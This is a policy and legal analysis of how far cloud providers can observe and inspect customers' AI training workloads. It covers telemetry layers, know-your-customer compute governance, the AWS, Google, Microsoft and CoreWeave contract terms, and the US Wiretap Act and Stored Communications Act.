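# Legal and contractual limits on cloud providers inspecting customer workloads

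## What a cloud provider can see and why governments want it to look

A cloud provider is a company that rents computing power to others over a network. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are among the largest. Their customers, or tenants, range from individuals and small firms to government agencies and the developers of advanced AI models, and many of them keep confidential material on the provider's machines. To reassure them, providers offer contracts that restrict when staff may open a customer's data, and some of their hardware keeps the data unreadable even to them. Communications law and data-protection law impose further restrictions. Together, these contracts and laws limit when a provider may inspect a workload, which is any computing job that a tenant runs, such as training a model or serving one to users.

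The limits matter for AI policy because governments want to know who is training the most capable models and on what scale, and often have only the developers' own reports to go on. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that these reports may become less reliable as the incentives to obscure them grow, and that cloud providers could serve as a check. How well providers can do this depends on what they can see, which depends on what the customer has rented.

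### Renting a cluster

Developers train frontier models (those at or near the most capable level) on specialised chips called AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100. A server, or node, typically holds eight of them, and a cluster joins many nodes through a fast internal network. The network matters as much as the chips because the chips exchange results continually during training. A developer therefore wants thousands of them side by side rather than scattered across a provider's sites.

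Customers can buy a small cluster through self-service. With AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, they reserve machines for a future date, and AWS places the machines close together on one network. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML is now available* (AWS, 2025) gave the limit as 64 machines for up to six months, or 512 chips at eight to a machine. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) reported that customers ordering more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider. For the largest orders, providers scrutinized the customer more closely and often designed a cluster for that customer alone.

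They wrote during a chip shortage, but the biggest contracts since then are even less like self-service. The AI developer Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, after a cheaper opening period, according to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). A provider that has negotiated an order on anything like this scale knows before the first job starts who the tenant is, how many chips it wants, how they will be connected and how long it will use them.

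Once the cluster is running, the provider and the customer each control part of it. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS looks after the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software behind its cloud services. A customer of EC2, AWS's service for renting raw machines, looks after the operating system, the applications and the login credentials. AWS drew this line to allocate security work, but it also roughly shows what each side can observe. The provider can measure a machine's power draw, count the traffic in and out, and switch the machine off, but it ordinarily has no login that would let it list the files.

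### Raw machines and managed models

This arrangement, in which the provider supplies the machines and the tenant chooses the software, is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). In a managed AI service, by contrast, the provider hosts a finished model, the customer sends it a prompt, and the provider's own systems have to process the text of the prompt to answer it.

Suppose a chemist asks an AI model how to make a dangerous compound. If the model is a managed service, the question passes through the provider's systems as text, which the provider could technically filter. If the chemist's employer runs its own model on rented machines, the provider sees network traffic, usually encrypted, and a brief change in power consumption.

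Heim and colleagues exclude services built on pre-configured models from their definition of a compute provider. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers how a cloud company might catch dangerous uses of AI. It says that when customers rent hardware and run their own models, monitoring content might require advances in confidential computing, the hardware isolation that keeps data unreadable to the provider during processing. Developers of frontier models train on raw machines because they need control over their own software. Governments most want information about this training, but providers have the least information about it.

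### Five layers of visibility

A cloud provider that rents out raw machines might look at anything from a customer's name to its code. Heim and colleagues divided this information into five layers, based on the privacy policies of large and small providers and conversations with people in the industry.

| Layer | Example | Routinely collected? | Can the tenant disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
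| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster telemetry | Power consumption, traffic between nodes | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node telemetry | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | By some providers | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Code and data | Training code, datasets, model settings | No | The provider does not normally see it |

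A cloud provider may hold tax identifiers, copies of identity documents and a log of where users connect from. These records are least reliable for the people regulators most want to find, because a determined customer can falsify much of the information or buy through a shell company. Since so few customers rent at frontier scale, Heim and colleagues think providers could afford to give them the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer's ultimate owner.

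Billing data are more reliable. The tenant pays by the chip-hour, so the provider has good reason to count chip-hours correctly. But the count gives only an upper limit on how much computing the tenant did. A tenant that rented ten thousand chips for a month could have used them for one large training run or twenty small ones, or left them idle.

Telemetry, the technical measurement of how machines behave, helps a provider narrow down what a customer might be running. Providers gather it at cluster level to keep the service healthy. Practice varies on node telemetry, which measures activity inside individual machines. The tools to collect it exist, and in six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024 commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often do so to optimise their services. Six interviews are weak evidence about a whole industry, however. *To Govern AI, We Must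 Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes operators' access as minimal and gives a shorter list: the number and type of chips, when they are in use, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. The designers of a monitoring scheme can safely assume that much access, but would need to ask each provider about node telemetry.

According to Heim and colleagues, providers will not inspect a customer's code and data without permission unless the health of the cluster requires it or the law compels them. A provider would have to inspect them to learn which dataset the customer used, what the model's architecture is, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

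A provider can keep a promise never to open customer data and still know a fair amount about what the customer is doing. Heim and colleagues concede that some metadata could expose details of a customer's data, and measurement is becoming more precise. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training, other AI use and non-AI computing on a single Nvidia H200 chip with 97% accuracy from its power draw alone. However, their probe took ten million readings a second, far more than billing requires.

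### Why regulators look to providers

The case for using providers as a source of information rests on the physical demands of training. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips. Nobody can acquire or operate that many without being noticed, a supplier can withhold them, and their use is easy to measure. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield call these properties detectability, excludability and quantifiability, and add the concentration of the supply chain as a fourth. Few firms rent out chips on this scale. Haranas (2026), in *AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft Top Gartner's Cloud AI Infrastructure List For 2026*, counts 17 companies, including niche players, in the research firm Gartner's comparison of the market. There are also few customers. Heim and Egan put the number of actors training at around 10²⁶ operations at fewer than a dozen in 2023. (An operation is a single addition or multiplication,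 and 10²⁶ was the reporting threshold in a US executive order of that year, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.) A regulator could therefore reach much of frontier training through a handful of companies that already keep the relevant records for billing.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its proposal on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that require banks to verify who their clients are. The scheme was meant to address a gap in US export controls, which kept Chinese firms from buying advanced chips but not from using the same chips through a cloud account. A cloud provider can also suspend access at any time, which a chip seller cannot do after a sale. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal that providers report large training runs by foreign customers followed similar reasoning.

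The argument has weak points, most of which its proponents acknowledge. A specialised model need not be large to have dangerous abilities. AlphaFold 2, a harmless system that predicts protein structures, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the executive order's threshold. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power needed for any given ability. Sharing sensitive commercial records more widely raises the chance of a leak, and officials could abuse the records.

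A tenant can also split its work among providers so that none of them sees all of it, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models tends to need about ten times the computing power of the last, so a developer trying to stay below a threshold set just above existing models would need more than ten providers. That holds only while someone keeps raising the threshold as models grow. Provider records are good evidence about very large runs by a single tenant but much poorer evidence about anything else.

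### Labs that are close to their landlords

Google trains models in its own data centres, and other labs rent from companies that invest in them or compete with them, so some of the most important developers are not arm's-length tenants of an independent provider. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, cites Anthropic's share prospectus to report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each Anthropic's supplier, investor, rival and customer. Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. They could tell how fast a rival is growing from identity and billing records alone, without opening any of its files. SpaceX is also both a supplier and a rival. In May 2026 it was training its own Grok 5 model at one of the two sites where Anthropic rents.

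A provider closely tied to a developer may also report little of what it sees. Heim and colleagues observe that when the two are the same firm or close partners, both profit from rapid progress and have unusually strong reasons to collude in false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protections and, for in-house computing, direct inspection by the regulator.

Ownership is also becoming less clear. Anthropic has begun to set up data centres under a plan named Anthropic Direct. Forlini writes that partners will secure and manage the buildings and lease Anthropic the computing power for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. It is not obvious who the "provider" would be under a rule written for cloud companies.

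In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) ask each AI company to log its own workloads in chip-hours and publish how it divides them. Their scheme doesn't need an independent cloud provider, but it again relies on developers' own records. Dean and Larsen accept that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development without additional auditing.

### A hypothetical tenant

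A hypothetical company rents 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days and describes its work as "scientific simulation".

The order is 78 times the 512-chip self-service limit, so the provider very likely negotiated it and ran some checks on the customer. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, it would cost about $432 million. The description is believable, because scientific simulations sometimes run on such chips, but the order is also about the right size for a frontier training run. It comes to 3.6 million chip-days, which falls between two published estimates of what 10²⁶ operations would take. Heim and Egan estimate about 2.9 million and Heim and colleagues 5.4 million, using different assumptions.

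Contracts and law determine whether a provider may look at what a tenant is doing, and the rules can differ for an invoice, a power reading and a file. Even a provider allowed to study every record it holds might lack the technical means to distinguish a simulation from a training run, especially if the tenant is trying to hide the training run. Whether customers would accept monitoring is a commercial and political question, since lawful, accurate monitoring can still drive tenants to a competitor.

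Reading a tenant's code would be the surest way to learn what the tenant is running, but it is also what contracts restrict most tightly. Counting the tenant's chip-hours should bother almost nobody, but it shows only that a frontier run was possible. Node telemetry falls somewhere between the two. Heim and colleagues regard it as metadata, close to what providers often collect already, but they still want providers to explain in their terms of service how they collect, store and use it. Heim and Egan advised regulators to keep to abstract measures that providers already have, because requirements that significantly reduce privacy would provoke an industry backlash and make US providers less attractive to customers.

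## Checking the contract: promises not to access customer data and their exceptions

A provider's privacy promise usually protects a defined category of material, called "content" or "customer data", and has exceptions. Anyone checking whether a provider may look at a workload should read the definitions first, because the provider is often free to use records that fall outside them. They should then read the exceptions, which determine when the provider may open the protected material, and check which other documents override the promise and how easily the provider can rewrite it.

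The *AWS Customer Agreement*, last updated on 1 June (AWS, 2026), is a convenient starting point because it is short, public and binding on any customer that has not negotiated other terms.

### What counts as content

AWS protects "Your Content", which covers software, data, text, audio, video and images that a customer transfers to AWS for processing, storage or hosting, plus any computational results the customer derives from them. A developer's training code and datasets clearly qualify, and so do the weights of the finished model (the numbers that training produces), since they are computational results.

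AWS treats "Account Information" separately. This is information about the customer, such as names, email addresses and billing details, that the customer provides when setting up or administering an account. AWS may use it in line with its privacy notice, so AWS needs no exception to check who has rented a cluster.

Telemetry does not fit the definition of Your Content or Account Information well. AWS takes power readings from its own equipment, so the customer does not transfer them to AWS, derive them from its own data, or provide them while administering an account. Telemetry of this kind therefore seems to fall outside Your Content, in which case the privacy clause, section 1.4, does not restrict it. The same is probably true of AWS's own count of chip-hours, although "billing information" is one of the examples of Account Information.

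A tenant could still object in some cases. If it sends its own performance logs to an AWS storage service, it has transferred them to AWS, so they are content. It might also argue that measurements detailed enough to reveal a model's design amount to indirect access. Section 1.4 offers little support for that argument, but a provider using such measurements would be relying on the fact that the contract doesn't mention them.

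Google's equivalent term is "Customer Data". An older version of Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* defined it by default as data that the customer or its users provide through the service. In April 2023 Google revised the definition in its main terms to deal with derived data. The service terms that Google had online in July 2026 exclude "resource identifiers, attributes, or other data labels". This exclusion would cover the name a customer gives a machine, but it would not clearly cover a power reading. It appears in a clause about where Google stores data, so a customer could dispute whether it applies elsewhere.

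### When AWS may open it

Under section 1.4, AWS may access or use content only "as necessary to maintain or provide the Services", or to comply with the law or a binding government order. The rule on disclosure is stricter, because AWS may give content to a government or any other third party only when necessary to comply with the law or such an order. An engineer who found a training script while repairing a storage fault would not have breached the contract, but AWS could not then volunteer the script to a regulator.

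AWS also promises to tell the customer about any such legal requirement or order, unless doing so would break the law or the order. A government that wanted to keep inspections secret from customers would therefore have to prohibit disclosure in its rule.

An official's informal request does not allow AWS to access or disclose a customer's content, because it is not binding. But it could end the customer's service, because Section 5.2 allows AWS to terminate the agreement immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities" and does not mention a binding order. AWS could therefore stop an entire training run at an official's request, even if it refused to show that official any files. A customer cut off this way also has no right to the 30 days that other departing customers get to retrieve their content.

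### How Google and Microsoft compare

Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, in the version online in June 2026, frames Google's permission to process customer data as an instruction from the customer. That instruction allows processing only to "provide, secure, and monitor" the services and technical support, and as the customer further specifies. Google may let its staff open the data only as strictly necessary to carry out those instructions.

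Under the January 2024 version of its *Products and Services Data Protection Addendum*, which it may have amended since, Microsoft could process customer data to provide its products and for some of its own business operations. These were billing and account management, staff and partner compensation, internal reporting and planning, and financial reporting. For these operations, Microsoft could calculate statistics about the data but could not access or analyse its content.

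| | AWS | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | 1 June 2026 | Addendum online in June 2026 | January 2024 |
| Protected material | What the customer transfers, and results it derives | What the customer provides, and data it derives | Data and software the customer provides |
| Permitted purposes | Maintain or provide the services | Provide, secure and monitor the services | Provide the products; run listed business operations without reading content |
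| Main doubt about a training check | Is it "necessary" to the service? | Does "monitor" extend to what customers do? | Does planning justify studying workloads? |
| When a revision takes effect | On posting | Immediately for the addendum, within limits | Generally at renewal or a new purchase |

### Would a check for frontier training fit?

Suppose a provider wants to open the training code of the hypothetical tenant that rented 40,000 chips for "scientific simulation" to check whether that description is true, even though no law requires it to.

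AWS's lawyers could argue that keeping a service running includes preventing dangerous or unlawful uses of it. AWS may suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to a third party or could expose AWS to liability, and it can hardly use that right without finding out what the customer is doing. AWS and the customer also both promise to obey export controls. Google's lawyers would have more support for this argument, because "secure" and "monitor" must mean something beyond "provide". They could also point to Google's documentation for Access Transparency, a log that shows customers when staff have accessed their content. It lists reviews initiated by Google among the reasons for access, including checks that a customer is complying with Google's terms of service.

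The tenant would reply that AWS must show that access is necessary, and that the cluster works equally well whatever model is running on it. AWS's right to suspend service does not include a right to search. AWS can suspend based on what it "reasonably determine[s]", and it can determine a good deal from invoices and power readings. AWS also wrote a separate exception for legal compliance, which it would need much less if "maintain or provide" already covered regulatory checks. Google has permission to monitor its services, which differs from permission to monitor its customers, and a customer is unlikely to instruct its supplier to investigate it.

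Microsoft's planning purposes offer another justification for examining workloads, because a provider building data centres has good reason to know how much of its capacity goes to large training runs. That would support compiling statistics across many customers, but it is a poor basis for checking a particular customer's account of its workload, and the ban on analysing content rules out reading the customer's code.

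The tenant has the better argument under all three sets of terms if the provider inspects customer content, though Google has an arguable case, especially if the tenant has breached a specific term. The tenant's argument is much weaker if the provider looks only at its own records. Microsoft relied on that distinction in 2025, when it investigated the Israeli military's use of Azure by reviewing its own business records rather than customer content.

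A legal mandate could allow AWS to open customer content, but perhaps less of it than the drafters expect, because section 1.4 permits this only as far as necessary to comply. If a rule required providers to report every customer who exceeds a certain number of chip-hours, AWS could comply using its billing records and would have no reason to open customer files. A government that wants providers to examine code has to require that specifically.

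### What frontier developers negotiate

The largest customers negotiate their own terms, so the standard terms are a poor guide to their contracts. Two such contracts are public because CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies redacted prices, liability caps and some other terms.

CoreWeave and Meta signed their *Master Services Agreement* in December 2023. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI dates from May 2025 and covers "bare metal" machines, on which the tenant controls nearly all the software. In September 2025, CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its agreements with OpenAI at up to about $22.4 billion and said the newest would power the training of OpenAI's most advanced models.

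| | Meta, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening customer data | To provide the service, or where the law requires | Only to comply with the law or a binding demand, after written notice |
| Assessing data for legal issues | No obligation | No obligation "(or right)" |
| Usage measurements | CoreWeave may monitor Meta's use and compile statistics | Only statistics on CoreWeave's own performance |
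| Suspension to protect CoreWeave's network | At CoreWeave's sole discretion | Not a listed ground |
| Breach of acceptable-use policy | A breach of contract | Indemnity only; CoreWeave cannot terminate |

Cloud providers commonly disclaim any obligation to assess customer data for material subject to particular legal requirements. Google does so, and so does CoreWeave in its contract with Meta. The disclaimer protects the provider from blame for failing to look. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI adds the words "(or right)" to the disclaimer, which makes it a restriction on looking at the data.

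The OpenAI contract also closes most of the gap that AWS's terms leave around telemetry. CoreWeave may record statistics such as uptime, error rates, capacity utilisation and security events, but only in connection with its own performance. The statistics must not enable anyone to discover OpenAI's data or confidential information. Confidential information includes technical or business information that CoreWeave obtains "through inspection or observation", if a reasonable person would understand it to be confidential. The fact that OpenAI has just begun a very large training run would probably qualify. CoreWeave may therefore measure how busy the cluster is, but would risk a breach if it used the figures to work out what OpenAI was training.

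CoreWeave's contract with Meta gives it far more freedom. CoreWeave may use the statistics for any internal business purpose as long as they do not identify Meta or its confidential information. That probably allows CoreWeave to study what kinds of jobs run on its machines, but not to send a regulator a voluntary report naming Meta. A separate clause lets CoreWeave access information and disclose it to a government body to address fraud or security problems, generally with notice to Meta. It is unclear how much customer data that clause covers, because CoreWeave also promises not to share such data except to provide the service or comply with the law.

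Two contracts are too few to show a trend, and they may differ partly because CoreWeave supplies Meta with managed software platforms as well as raw infrastructure. Other developers may not have terms like these. Anthropic signed a multiyear deal with CoreWeave in April 2026, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reported that the companies would not disclose precise financial terms. Smaller customers accept CoreWeave's *Terms of Service*, which refer them to a general privacy policy on how the company collects, uses and shares their data.

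The OpenAI contract is still a serious problem for any scheme that relies on providers volunteering to classify workloads. The tenants that regulators most want to know about have the most bargaining power, and at least one of them has used it to restrict the measurements such a scheme would need. That leaves legal compulsion, since CoreWeave may access OpenAI's data to comply with a law or regulation, or with a binding demand from an agency that has oversight authority over CoreWeave. A government that plans to send demands to cloud companies should first give some agency clear authority over them.

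### Cutting off a customer

A provider that cannot inspect a workload may still be able to stop it. AWS may suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm other customers or create liability, or could be fraudulent. It may also suspend a customer for a material breach of the agreement, which includes its list of forbidden uses, called the acceptable-use policy. Google added terms on enforcing its own acceptable-use policy in February 2023. The monitoring service ConductAtlas, in a machine-generated summary of the *Google Cloud Terms* dated 12 October 2026, reports that Google may suspend a customer that does not fix a violation within 24 hours.

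These policies are aimed at fraud, attacks on other systems, illegal material and similar abuse. A large training run is not in itself any of these, so the provider would need something more, such as evidence that the customer had lied about its identity or was under sanctions. AWS customers promise that neither they nor their owners appear on sanctions lists. The terms of managed AI services, by contrast, often allow the provider to log prompts and review them for abuse.

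AWS's acceptable-use policy also allows it to investigate suspected violations, but the main agreement prevails over any policy that conflicts with it. AWS therefore could not rely on the acceptable-use policy to open files that section 1.4 protects. It could rely on a service term that expressly permitted this, because the *Service Terms*, which contain rules for individual products, prevail over both the agreement and the policies.

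CoreWeave has much less freedom under its contract with OpenAI. It may suspend service only for non-payment, during agreed outages, because of events beyond its control, at OpenAI's request, or when a legal order expressly requires it or a regulator makes a binding demand. If OpenAI used the machines unlawfully or broke the acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave's only remedy would be to have OpenAI cover the cost of resulting third-party claims. CoreWeave could therefore learn of a dangerous training run and have no contractual right to stop it until an authority intervened.

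Providers have more freedom before a contract starts. In its Azure terms, Microsoft reserves the right to accept, decline or propose changes to a request for future capacity, and aims to answer within seven days. It could use that time to ask the customer in writing what the machines are for. The customer might lie, but Microsoft could compare the written answer with later billing and telemetry, and would not have to open any customer data to get it.

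### Rewriting the promise

AWS may change its standard agreement at any time by posting a new version. The change takes effect on posting unless AWS announces it by email with a different date, and customers accept it by continuing to use the service. AWS gives at least 30 days' notice before raising a fee, 90 days before an adverse change to its service-level commitments, and usually 12 months before withdrawing an important feature, but under section 10 it could weaken its privacy promise without notice. Australian consumers and small businesses are an exception, and get 30 days' notice of changes that AWS reasonably considers materially adverse to them.

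A provider could therefore easily add a monitoring clause for customers on standard terms. A tenant in the middle of a three-month training run could object, but in practice it would have to accept the clause or move its work elsewhere.

Google has some similar powers. Under the terms it supplied for the UK government's procurement marketplace, continued use of its cloud platform after a material update counts as consent (Google, 2026). Google normally waits 30 days before material changes to its online policies take effect, but changes to the data processing addendum apply immediately. A separate clause reduces the risk by limiting what Google may change there. In earlier versions, that clause barred changes that expanded Google's processing of customers' personal data, unless the law required them. Training code and model weights often contain no personal data, so a frontier developer should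 check whether the current limit also protects them.

Under Microsoft's January 2024 addendum, the terms in force when a customer bought or renewed a subscription generally stayed fixed until the next renewal, though Microsoft could add terms for new features. OpenAI has firmer protection in its contract with CoreWeave. The published text gives CoreWeave no right to change the terms on its own, and the parties attached the acceptable-use policy as an exhibit rather than linking to a page CoreWeave could edit.

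### Controls on the provider's own staff

Cloud customers cannot easily tell whether a provider's engineer has opened their files. Google lets customers audit its compliance where privacy law requires it, and may charge them for the audit. Otherwise, they can read reports by an independent auditor, who examines Google's security controls at least once a year. Neither method is likely to detect a single case of improper access to a customer's data.

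Some providers offer technical controls that let customers review or approve staff access to their data. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, an engineer who needs to see customer data during a support case must ask the customer, who can refuse. Microsoft skips this step in certain emergencies and for external legal demands. Google's Access Transparency records staff access and the reason for it. With a companion product, Access Approval, Google asks for the customer's consent beforehand in many cases.

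AWS relies more on preventing access. Since 2023 its *Service Terms* have included a commitment that staff have no technical means of reading content on EC2 machines built on its Nitro hardware. Because those terms prevail over the main agreement, a tenant on such a machine could argue that AWS can no longer rely on the exception for maintaining the service. None of these controls covers invoices or power readings, but they make secret inspection of content much harder, and a provider would have to switch off or work around a safeguard it had advertised.

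### What a wronged tenant could recover

If AWS inspects a US customer's data without permission, the customer can recover little under the standard AWS agreement. The agreement excludes both sides' liability for lost profits, indirect losses and "the value of Your Content", which are the main losses a developer would suffer if an inspection exposed its model weights. It also caps AWS's liability at what the customer paid for the relevant services in the 12 months before the liability arose.

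For the hypothetical tenant, whose 90-day cluster costs about $432 million, the cap would depend on when the improper inspection happened. After the tenant had paid its first monthly bill, the cap would be about $144 million. In the first week it might be close to zero, unless the tenant had paid in advance. The tenant would normally have to bring its claim in private arbitration, though the arbitrator could order AWS to stop looking.

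EU customers are better off because AWS does not exclude or cap its liability to them for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. This matters for monitoring because a provider that inspects a workload does so on purpose. It is less clear whether a good-faith inspection based on a mistaken reading of the contract would count as misconduct.

CoreWeave's liability for an unauthorised inspection depends heavily on how the breach is classified. For breaches of confidentiality, its contract with OpenAI neither caps liability nor excludes lost revenue and indirect losses. Breaches of security standards and data-processing terms have a separate cap, which is redacted. OpenAI would therefore present an unauthorised inspection as a breach of confidentiality, and the contract's broad definition of confidential information would support that argument. Meta cannot easily do the same. Its contract also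 leaves confidentiality breaches uncapped, but excludes breaches of the privacy or security sections from that category and applies a redacted cap to them.

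## Checking US communications law: when a provider may look at what it carries and stores

Federal law limits what a US cloud provider may do with customers' communications, even where the contract does not address the subject. The Wiretap Act covers communications on their way from sender to recipient, and the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers those in storage. Both took roughly their present form in 1986, when few people used email. The statutes treat reading a communication and disclosing it as separate acts, and a provider usually has more freedom to read than to disclose.

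### Does the law cover a rented cluster?

Neither statute mentions model weights or AI training, so a lawyer would start with the definitions. *Privacy*, a guide to the SCA by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), sets out the main ones. An "electronic communication" includes any transfer of data by wire or optical cable over a system that affects interstate or foreign commerce. The definition requires no human sender or reader. A dataset that a developer uploads easily qualifies, and the numbers that thousands of chips exchange during training probably do too.

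A provider could dispute that last point by citing *United States v. Ropp* (2004). In that case, a federal trial court in California held that keystrokes travelling down a cable from a keyboard to its computer were not electronic communications, because that link did not affect interstate commerce. Signals between two chips in one server look rather like those keystrokes, but traffic across a whole cluster that a customer controls from another state does not.

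The SCA applies to electronic communication services (ECS), which let users send or receive communications, and remote computing services (RCS), which offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. Renting out raw machines fits the RCS definition almost exactly. One company can be both. Bloomberg Law's *Uncertainty in the Cloud* (2012) describes a California ruling, *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), that treated social media sites as an ECS for unopened messages and as an RCS for messages that users had opened and kept. A cloud provider could likewise be an ECS when it carries traffic between a tenant's machines and an RCS when it stores the tenant's files.

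For files, the RCS rules matter more than the ECS rules. The ECS rules protect only content in "electronic storage", which means temporary copies made during transmission and copies kept for backup. Courts disagree about what counts as a backup. In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), the federal appeals court for the western states counted emails that users had read and left on a server. But even that court accepted that a user's only copy of a message is not a backup. The working copy of a training dataset is often the only copy in the cloud.

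The RCS rules in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* protect content that the provider received electronically from the customer, and anything "created by means of computer processing" of that content. That phrase fits model weights well, since training creates them by processing the tenant's data. But the wording has gaps. A tenant that ships its dataset on physical drives has not sent it electronically, and a web crawler running on the cluster receives pages from other people's sites rather than from the tenant. A court might still treat the tenant as the source in both cases, because the tenant arranged the transfer.

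Some large deals may fall outside the SCA's disclosure rules, because those rules apply only to services offered to the public. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a company that let outside consultants use its internal email was not serving the public. AWS does serve the public, but a company that builds a cluster for one developer, or leases part of its own capacity to a rival as SpaceX does to Anthropic, has a better argument that it doesn't. If a court accepted that argument, the contract would be the tenant's main protection against the company disclosing the tenant's files.

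### Reading stored files

The SCA does little to stop a provider from reading what it stores. Section 2701 makes it a crime to access an ECS facility without authorisation and obtain stored communications, with up to five years in prison for a first offence committed for commercial advantage. But section 2701(c)(1) exempts conduct that the provider has authorised. This self-access exception protects an engineer who opens a tenant's files on the company's instructions, but would not protect one who opened them out of curiosity or to sell them. A provider that acts only as an RCS hardly needs the exception, because the offence concerns ECS facilities.

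The leading case is *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003). Nationwide suspected that Richard Fraser, one of its insurance agents, was disloyal, and searched its own server for his emails. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the search did not violate the SCA, because Nationwide ran the email system and had authorised the search itself. Nationwide ran that system for its own business, whereas a cloud tenant pays for space on someone else's machines. A judge might therefore read the exception more narrowly for cloud providers, but the statute does not mention this difference.

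Microsoft relied on similar freedom in 2012, when it searched a blogger's Hotmail account to find out who was leaking its software. The search became public in 2014 through a criminal case against a former employee. Microsoft said its terms of service allowed the search, but after public criticism it promised to refer such cases to the police.

A tenant that wants to stop its provider from looking at its stored files must therefore rely on its contract and on technical barriers. The SCA starts to help the tenant when the provider wants to disclose what it found.

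### Reading traffic in transit

The Wiretap Act restricts the provider's own reading much more. It bans intercepting a communication, which means using a device to acquire its contents. In *Fraser*, the court held that an interception must occur while the message is in transit. A provider that copies data from the network during a training run may therefore be intercepting it. If the provider instead opens a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) an hour after the tenant stored it, the SCA applies.

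The Wiretap Act can still protect a message while it is briefly stored on a server. In *United States v. Councilman* (2005), prosecutors alleged that an online bookseller, which also provided email accounts to book dealers, had copied the dealers' incoming messages from Amazon to gain a commercial advantage. The federal appeals court in Boston held that messages stored momentarily on the way to the recipient were still electronic communications that someone could intercept.

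Telemetry is different because it does not normally reveal "contents", which the Act defines as the substance, purport or meaning of a communication. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation* (2014) that "contents" means the intended message, not record information about the message. Measuring how much traffic passes between two machines is therefore unlikely to be interception, and power readings involve no communication. A separate federal statute, the Pen Register Act, restricts recording addressing and routing information, but it allows providers to do so for billing, for operating and maintaining their service, and for protecting the service and its users from abuse.

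A provider that wants to read the traffic needs an exception. Section 2511(2)(a)(i) lets its staff intercept communications when necessary to provide the service or protect the provider's "rights or property". Telephone companies used this exception to catch customers who evaded call charges. In *United States v. Auler* (1976), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld one such investigation but ruled that a company may intercept only as much as it needs to protect itself.

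The exception would help a provider whose tenant had paid with a stolen card or was attacking the provider's network. It fits poorly when the tenant pays its bills and the provider only wants to know what the tenant is training. The provider could argue that it needs to protect itself from penalties for serving a sanctioned company. That argument would be stronger if identity or payment records already gave grounds for suspicion, but even then the provider could probably confirm the customer's identity without reading the training traffic.

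The Act also excludes equipment that a provider uses in the "ordinary course of its business". Courts disagree about how much that covers. In one case, Gmail users and people who had written to them sued Google for scanning emails to target advertisements and build profiles. Google argued that the exception covered its normal business practices. In September 2013 Judge Lucy Koh refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that the exception covers only interception that helps to deliver the messages or is incidental to delivering them.

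Other judges have read the exception more broadly. In *Kirch v. Embarq* (2012), an internet provider had let an advertising company test its technology on customers' traffic. The federal appeals court in Denver found that the provider had not broken the law, because it had no more access to the traffic than in the ordinary course of its business. Under Judge Koh's reading, a check for frontier training would almost certainly fall outside the exception, since the cluster delivers its traffic equally well without one. Under a broader reading, a provider might succeed if it used equipment it already had for running the network. A provider planning to inspect traffic across many customers would be unwise to depend on the broader reading.

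Consent is a safer basis. Under the federal Act, one party to a communication can usually consent for both. California and some other states require everyone's consent, but a tenant is both sender and recipient of traffic between its own machines. The consent must also match the purpose of the inspection. Judge Koh found that a term allowing Google to screen for objectionable content could at most show consent to that screening, not to scanning for advertising. By the same reasoning, a tenant that agrees to security monitoring has not clearly agreed to let its provider work out what kind of model it is training.

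### Disclosing what the provider finds

Section 2702 of the SCA limits what a provider may disclose voluntarily. A covered provider may not give content to anyone unless an exception applies. The ban covers records about a customer only when the recipient is a "governmental entity", and the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010) expressly lets a provider give records to anyone else.

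The SCA lets a provider voluntarily show a customer's invoices to a competitor but not to the Commerce Department, because it also regulates how government obtains records. An agency can subpoena basic details such as a customer's name, session times, length and type of service, and means of payment. For most other records it needs the customer's consent, a warrant, or a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. If providers could volunteer records to the government, an agency could avoid these requirements by asking a cooperative company. Private businesses have ordinary reasons to exchange records, such as processing payments or checking credit, and the SCA leaves them to agree their own terms.

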